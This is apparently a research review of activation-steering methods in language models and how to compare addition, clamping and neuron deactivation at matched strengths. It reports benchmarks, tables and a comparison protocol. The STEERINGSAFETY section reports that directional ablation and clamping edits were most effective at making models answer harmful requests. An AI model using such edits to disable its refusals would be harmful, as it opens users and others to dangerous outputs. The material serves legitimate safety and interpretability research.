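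The direction of a shift was less predictable. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Steering towards harmful answers made Llama agree with toxic statements much more often but had little effect on how often Qwen did. Two addition methods both reduced invented facts in Llama, but one increased and the other reduced another kind of hallucination, in which the model contradicts the text in the prompt.

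The table shows improvement on the target behaviour divided by entanglement. Entanglement can't be negative, so a negative ratio means the target behaviour moved the wrong way. DIM removes a direction at every layer. ACE replaces the projection with a reference value at one layer, which makes it a kind of clamp. The other three methods use addition.

| Target and model | DIM | ACE | CAA | PCA | LAT |
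|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful answers, Gemma | none | 5.96 | 0.00 | −0.25 | −0.73 |
| More harmful answers, Llama | 6.50 | 7.72 | 0.87 | 0.53 | −0.28 |
| More harmful answers, Qwen | 4.48 | 9.40 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Less hallucination, Gemma | −0.66 | −0.96 | 0.04 | −0.79 | −0.31 |
| Less hallucination, Llama | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.77 | 1.71 | 0.19 |
| Less hallucination, Qwen | 0.49 | 1.16 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
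| Less bias, Gemma | 5.22 | 2.00 | −0.41 | 1.77 | 7.05 |
| Less bias, Llama | 5.46 | 4.08 | 4.14 | 2.12 | 1.40 |
| Less bias, Qwen | 6.76 | 2.09 | −0.05 | 5.18 | 8.70 |

Edits that overwrite the projection were far better at making models answer harmful requests, but they had no such advantage on the other targets. An addition method had the best ratio for bias in two of the three models, and no method reliably reduced hallucination. The ranking was more consistent across sizes of one model, since the best method for bias was the same in Qwen models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

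Siu and colleagues also tried applying each edit only to prompts that resembled the target. For harmful requests, this worked as well as the strongest unrestricted edits and caused fewer side effects. It worked poorly for bias, probably because prompts about bias look much like ordinary prompts, so the edit switched on too often.

### How much evidence each edit has

The amount of cross-concept evidence varies a great deal between edits.

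| Edit | Broadest tests | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 150 concepts on 50 prompts (Fan and colleagues); 67 behaviours (Ong and colleagues) | Mostly small models |
| Clamping SAE features | 500 concepts per layer (Wu and colleagues); 29 features (Anthropic) | Wu and colleagues retuned the strength for each concept |
| Caps and floors | A floor on the same 500 concepts; otherwise a few behaviours, such as cheating and honesty | Little evidence on caps beyond cheating |
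| Deactivating units | Categories in three classification tasks; about 20 languages | Few tests on open-ended writing |
| Directional ablation | Harmfulness, two kinds of hallucination and two of bias (Siu and colleagues) | Few kinds of concept |

Most tests of addition use difference-of-averages or decoder vectors, most tests of clamping use SAE features, and most tests of deactivation use neurons. An apparent difference between methods can therefore come from the vectors, features or neurons they were tested on. Ronge and colleagues found a feature labeled "references to coffee" that actually responded to the letters "coff". When they suppressed it on a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". Clamping that feature to zero could cause a similar error, because the problem comes from the feature and its label.

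The comparison in *STEERINGSAFETY* has a similar weakness. DIM, ACE and CAA all use a difference of averages, but CAA takes it from multiple-choice questions and leaves the user's prompt unedited. PCA and LAT find their directions in other ways. These differences may explain some of ablation's advantage on harmful requests. The choice of layer can also bias a comparison. In *CLaS-Bench*, SAE steering worked best at layer 25 with a coefficient of 15, so a test at an early layer would favour difference-of-averages vectors.

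Tests that keep the units fixed are more informative. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) compared two edits to the same neurons in three models: setting each neuron to its maximum, which is clamping, and raising it by that maximum, which is addition. In nine comparisons of how well the edits shifted the output from English to Dutch, Indonesian or Malay, the two methods' scores never differed by more than about 5 points, although scores ranged from 7 to 66 depending on the model and language.

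Gurgurov and colleagues clamped at the average, which stops pushing once the model writes in the target language, and this scored 7 to 13 points lower than addition. The gap is smaller here, where the clamp is at the maximum and keeps pushing on most tokens. This suggests that much of addition's advantage in their experiment came from the size of the push.

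## How to match strengths for a fair comparison

A setting of 8 means something different for each method. Addition changes a value by 8, clamping sets the value to 8, and deactivation turns off 8 neurons.

If addition at strength 8 damages the text more than deactivating 8 neurons, we learn about those two settings but very little about the methods. A fair comparison has to hold something equal, such as the size of the change to the activations or the change in behaviour, and which method does better can depend on that choice.

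### Equal push relative to the residual stream

One option is to give every edit the same push, measured against the residual stream. *How Far Can You Steer?* does this for addition. It scales all the steering vectors in a layer to the same length, m, and defines the relative strength as

η = |α| × m / r

where α is the coefficient and r is the average length of the unsteered residual stream vector at that layer. For the other edits, the root-mean-square push from the previous sections, divided by r, gives the same measure.

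For the earlier direction, whose projection has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, a clamp value of 16.9 matches an addition of 8. Setting the projection to zero is too large a push, so the matching edit removes only 74 per cent of the projection. No clamp matches an addition of 3, because a clamp's push is never smaller than the standard deviation.

This rule takes little compute because it needs no generated text. The size of a push also predicts some of the damage. Across the settings that *How Far Can You Steer?* selected, η had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the rise in loss on Wikipedia text.

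But equal pushes can have very different effects. The same paper applied pushes of η = 0.2 at seven depths in four models and measured how much the other behaviours changed when one was steered. The average change in probability was about 0.036 at 42 per cent of the way through the model and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other depths. Equal pushes in different directions within a layer can also differ in effect, as the Neuron Persona Library's many failed pushes of equal length showed.

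### When a matched push looks inert

Matching push size works especially badly when one of the edits deactivates a sparse feature. The earlier feature is active at 4 on 1 per cent of tokens, so to match its deactivation, addition could add only 0.4 at each token. That is a tenth of the feature's usual active value and would probably have no visible effect.

Increasing deactivation to match addition is no better. Matching the push of an addition of 8 would require deactivating 400 such features, if their vectors are at right angles, because 400 × 0.4² = 8². The model might then lose 400 concepts, which would make deactivation look very destructive.

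In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) show how much size matters in real models. They gave each model a prompt with ten worked examples of a task, such as English words with their Spanish translations, followed by a new word. In a second version, they shuffled the answers among the examples. The difference between the two prompts' activations at the last token is the natural change, which the model makes by itself when the examples are correct.

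They then steered the model on the shuffled prompt, using a vector averaged from the outputs of a few attention heads on correct prompts. In the table, 0 means no improvement, and 1 means as much improvement as replacing the last token's activation with the one from the correct prompt at that layer and every later one.

| Edit at one layer | Qwen2.5-7B, present to past tense | Llama 3.1 8B, English to Spanish |
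|---|---|---|
| Steering vector at its tuned length | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Same vector at the length of the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Correct prompt's own activation | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Natural change, stretched to the tuned length | 0.61 | −0.10 |
| Another task's vector, same length | 0.67 | −0.03 |
| Random direction, same length | 0.18 | −0.32 |

The tuned vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. When shortened to the natural length, they had almost no effect. In Qwen, the effect shrank roughly in proportion to the length (0.54 / 77 is 0.007), so the vector was about as effective per unit of length as before. Comparing every edit only at its natural size would have made this vector look useless.

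Replacing the whole activation with the one from the correct prompt is similar to clamping every direction at once. Doing this at a single layer also had almost no effect, so an edit can produce natural values and still fail to change the answer.

The last three rows give results for vectors of the same length in other directions. In Llama, only the intended vector helped. In Qwen, a vector for a different task worked about as well, so success at that length is weak evidence that the vector represents the task. Shih and colleagues studied one task per model, chosen because steering worked well on it, so other tasks may behave differently.

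### Equal multiple of the largest natural activation

For a unit whose largest recorded activation is M, this rule uses the same multiple, k, for both edits:

addition: s = kM

clamping: c = kM

AxBench set its strengths this way. The rule is more useful for comparing features than for comparing edits, because with the same k, addition can raise an active feature to as much as (k + 1)M, while clamping sets it to kM. Deactivation has no strength to adjust, since its k is always 0.

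M also depends on the text it comes from, and the choice of text can matter more than the choice of edit. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* tried six edits on the same neurons in three small models, aiming to move answers from Indonesian to 14 other languages. The score is the share of test sentences on which the edit made the target-language answer more likely relative to the Indonesian one. The averages below are slightly higher than the paper's, which seem to divide the total for 14 languages by 15.

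| Edit to the target language's neurons | Qwen | Gemma | SeaLLMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clamp at the maximum from target-language text | 96% | 96% | 99% |
| Clamp at the median from target-language text | 96% | 95% | 97% |
| Clamp at the maximum in the current sentence | 70% | 85% | 69% |
| Add the maximum in the current sentence | 68% | 83% | 66% |
| Set to zero | 44% | 45% | 44% |
| Clamp at the 10th percentile | 19% | 15% | 10% |

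Switching from clamping to addition again changed the result by only 1 to 3 points. Taking the maximum from the current sentence instead of from target-language text changed it by 11 to 30 points. That makes sense, because neurons for Thai are hardly active in an Indonesian sentence, so their maximum there is low.

The score counts a tiny shift the same as a large one, so it can't distinguish between the two strongest clamps. The paper also measured side effects for only those two. Applying the maximum clamp to one language's neurons during a task in another language lowered accuracy on XWinograd, a test of common sense, by 3.4 to 7.2 points. Without the same figures for the weaker edits, we can't tell whether the extra effect was worth the extra damage.

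### Equal change in output probabilities

Instead of measuring the push, a researcher can measure how much it changes the model's predictions. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P(z) is the probability of next token z without the edit and Q(z) is its probability with the edit, then

KL = sum over all tokens z of P(z) × ln(P(z) / Q(z))

KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. In the earlier wedding example, it is about 0.7 at a coefficient of 2.

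Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, average this over neutral prompts unrelated to the target behaviour. They adjust each vector's coefficient, c, until the average is between 0.09 and 0.11. For small edits along a direction v,

KL ≈ ½c² × vᵀFv

where the matrix F describes how sensitive the model's predictions are to movement in each direction. If vᵀFv is 0.002 for one direction and 0.2 for another, reaching a KL of 0.1 takes a coefficient of 10 for one and 1 for the other. With equal coefficients, their KL divergences would differ by a factor of 100, which is why Luo and colleagues don't regard pushes of equal length as equal doses.

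Matching by KL works well for comparing two directions under the same kind of edit, but I would not use it to compare addition with deactivation. Deactivating a baseball feature changes almost nothing on neutral prompts, which is its main advantage. To reach a KL of 0.1 on those prompts, you would have to deactivate more and more units until that advantage disappeared. Measuring KL on prompts about baseball avoids this, but then the KL also includes the intended change.

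Matching by KL can lead to a different conclusion from matching by push length, even when KL is a sensible choice. In *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) copied SAE features for grammatical number between singular and plural sentences, which could make a model prefer "are" to "is". They did this once with the encoder's own feature values and once with refitted values that reconstructed the activations at least as well. Then they rescaled the refitted edit to match the original.

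The original edit made the new answer more likely than the old one on 175 of 304 Llama inputs. When the refitted edit had the same total length as the original, it lost 11 of these changes and added one on another input, but when it had the same KL, it gave the same result as the original on every input. The average gap between the two edits' effects was 0.181 logits with length matching and 0.021 with KL matching. However, on 24 inputs about "himself" and "herself", matching the length separately at each token brought the effects closer than matching KL did, with a gap of 0.012 compared with 0.047.

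Zhang and colleagues matched each input using the model's output on that same input, so their method can diagnose a difference but can't set a strength in advance. When they built edits that differed more from the original, they could match only 16 of 40 gender inputs. A wider search across all their tasks matched many of the inputs that had failed, and these generally had larger gaps than the inputs matched at first. Leaving out unmatched cases can therefore make two edits look more alike than they are.

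### Equal on-target effect

Someone choosing an edit usually wants a certain change in behaviour at the lowest cost. Let E(θ) be the on-target effect at strength θ, and D(θ) a side effect. For each edit, find the strength at which

E(θ) = E*

where E* is the chosen level, and compare D(θ) at those strengths. Coefficients, clamp values and neuron counts then need no common unit.

The methods being compared need a common goal. Deactivation removes a concept, so it should be compared with subtracting the direction and clamping to a low value, not with an addition that promotes the concept, which is a different task. Some edits will never reach the target effect E* for some concepts, and these cases should count as failures.

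Researchers can also reverse the rule by limiting the damage and comparing the effects. *How Far Can You Steer?* allowed a loss of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on three multiple-choice tests and looked for the most effective coefficient within each limit. It then fixed the coefficients and tested them on new questions.

The average gain in behaviour was nearly the same in testing (0.124) as in tuning (0.125), but the limits on damage were met less reliably. With a limit of 1 point, 24 of the 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction had a usable coefficient, and only 9 of those passed on both behaviour and damage in the new test. With a limit of 3 points, 40 of 55 passed. Sampling noise probably explains some of the failures at 1 point, because the pass mark allowed for uncertainty.

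The coefficients chosen under the 3-point limit also worsened results that the limit didn't cover. Accuracy on GSM8K maths word problems fell by 10 points on average, though this was measured on only 64 questions, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6 per cent.

### Whole curves of effect against damage

Comparing edits at a single E* can mislead if one edit has a lower D at low strengths and another has a lower D at high strengths. Running each edit at many strengths and plotting D against E shows where the curves cross. If one edit's curve is lower everywhere, that edit is better at any level of E the user needs.

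In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this for 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, with up to 500 concepts. They put eleven side effects, from lost fluency to social bias, on a common scale and averaged them. Side effects generally increased with the concept's presence in the text. No activation steering method got more of the concept into the text than prompting did without also causing more side effects.

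The methods ranked differently on different side effects, and a single average hides those differences. Weak steering improved some unrelated scores, and steering in the opposite direction removed or reversed those gains. None of the 23 methods clamps a unit to a fixed value or deactivates units, so these curves don't show how addition, clamping and deactivation compare.

A curve also applies only to the prompts used to measure it. Adding a difference-of-averages vector to the smaller Gemma model raised the concept score by 0.31 both on English prompts and on prompts in four other languages, but it reduced how well replies addressed the instruction by 0.27 in English and 0.61 in the other languages. Matching the on-target effect in English would therefore be a poor guide to the side effects in other languages.

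Curves need to show absolute values as well as slopes. *ScopeSAE*, which presents an SAE that reads a different layer for different tokens, reports how much four side effects grew when the strength doubled from 10 to 20. The paper calls the edited outputs "clamped", but the edit is addition, because it adds to a feature's activation or subtracts from it. The table gives two of the measures, the perplexity ratio (perplexity with the edit divided by perplexity without it) and entropy (how spread out the next-token probabilities are).

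| Type of SAE | Growth in perplexity ratio | Growth in entropy change |
|---|---|---|
| ScopeSAE | 1.60 times | 1.73 times |
| TopK | 4.34 times | 1.75 times |
| RouteSAE | 1.98 times | 1.99 times |
| ReLU | 1.67 times | 2.64 times |
| Gated | 1.67 times | 2.65 times |

TopK was by far the worst on perplexity and nearly the best on entropy, which is another reason to measure several side effects. The paper gives only these growth factors, so it's unclear which SAE did the least damage. For example, a perplexity ratio that rises from 5 to 8 grows 1.6 times, and one that rises from 1.1 to 4.8 grows more than four times, but the first is worse at both strengths.

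### A dial for deactivation

Deactivation has no coefficient, so a sweep must vary its strength another way, most obviously by changing the number of units deactivated. Equal steps in that number can have very unequal effects. In *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025), zeroing the most active 1 per cent of neurons lowered performance on medical tasks by 20 per cent, zeroing 5 per cent lowered it by 62.6 per cent, and zeroing all of them lowered it by 93 per cent.

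*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) describes a more extreme case in small Llama models. Deactivating one, two or three of four critical neurons did mild damage, but deactivating all four raised perplexity by up to five or six orders of magnitude. A sweep over how many of these neurons to deactivate would therefore have no setting with intermediate damage.

Partial scaling gives finer control. It keeps the set of units fixed and shrinks each activation a by a fraction b:

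a′ = (1 − b)a

At b = 0.5, an activation of 4 becomes 2, and at b = 1 it becomes 0. The change in activation is proportional to b. Values above 1 reverse the unit's contribution, which may help when setting the unit to zero has too little effect, as seems to have been the case for the language neurons above. Unlike a negative clamp, this leaves inactive units at zero.

Strength can also be varied through the number of layers edited, for example by removing a direction at 1, 4 or 16 layers. This gives only coarse control, and later layers can write the direction back, so the edit may have little effect until it covers most of them. Changing the number of layers also changes where the edit acts. Partial scaling seems the best way to match strengths, with a few different set sizes as a check.

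The choice of replacement value also needs to be checked. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) replaced the same neurons' activations with zero, their average, or their value on a different input. All three supported the conclusion that removing a domain's own neurons hurts performance in that domain more than removing other domains' neurons does.

### Random directions and random units

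Random control directions should also match the steering vectors in strength. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, random directions barely changed the target behaviour on average, whether they were matched to the steering vectors by length or by KL divergence on unrelated prompts.

Beating a random direction is fairly easy, because in a space with thousands of dimensions a random direction is almost at right angles to any steering vector. A harder control computes a vector from the original pairs of texts, but randomly swaps which text in each pair counts as having the concept. Luo and colleagues compared both controls with a vector against flattery in Qwen3-14B, at matched KL. None of 320 random directions had as large an effect as the real vector, but 4 of 320 shuffled vectors did.

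Those four were close to the real vector, with cosine similarities above 0.8, and a quarter of all the shuffled vectors had similarities above 0.5. A shuffled vector may therefore work because it is similar to the real one. Reporting the similarities alongside the effects lets readers judge this.

For deactivation, *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) deactivated as many random neurons as chosen ones and measured perplexity. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) also took the random neurons from the same part of the model as the chosen ones and, as a separate control, deactivated neurons with unusually large weights. Neither of these two controls caused the collapse that came from deactivating the chosen neurons. Random neurons should also be about as active as the chosen ones.

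### A protocol for comparing the three edits

Suppose a model mentions baseball in 60 per cent of its replies to prompts about sport, and the aim is to reduce this to 20 per cent. The figures are invented, but the steps would be the same for other concepts.

1. **Keep everything but the edit the same.** Use the same SAE features or neurons at the same layer for all three methods. Subtract a fixed amount from each unit, clamp it to a low or negative value, or scale it towards zero.

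2. **Tune on separate prompts.** Give each method the same number of trial strengths. If subtracting 4 leaves baseball in 30 per cent of replies and subtracting 6 leaves it in 16 per cent, a straight line between them suggests 5.4. Run the model at 5.4 to check, because the response may not be straight, and then fix the strength.

3. **Check the match on new prompts.** If one method now gives 20 per cent and another 28, the comparison is no longer at an equal effect. Report the gap, and include the curves from the sweep so that readers can see what happens at other levels.

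4. **Measure several side effects.** Include related topics such as cricket, long written answers, mathematics and perplexity on well-written text. Ong and colleagues found that the similarity between steering directions explained at most 23 per cent of the side effects they observed, so geometry alone can't tell a researcher which ones to skip.

5. **Run the controls.** Give random directions the same push as the subtraction, and deactivate random units that match the chosen ones in number, layer and typical activity. Use several random draws, since one may be unusual.

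6. **Repeat over many concepts and report the spread.** Give the median, the range of the middle half, and the number of concepts on which each method missed the target.

Researchers who have found steering vectors unreliable also recommend always reporting any loss in performance, testing on benchmarks that other groups use, and publishing cases where the method fails. Small versions of popular benchmarks reduce the compute needed. Some rise in perplexity is harmless, because a model steered away from toxic language should assign a lower probability to toxic text.

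The spread in the last step can change the choice of method. If deactivation raises perplexity by a median of 1 per cent but misses the target on 15 of 50 concepts, while subtraction raises it by 4 per cent and misses on 2, the better method depends on whether the user can test each concept first.
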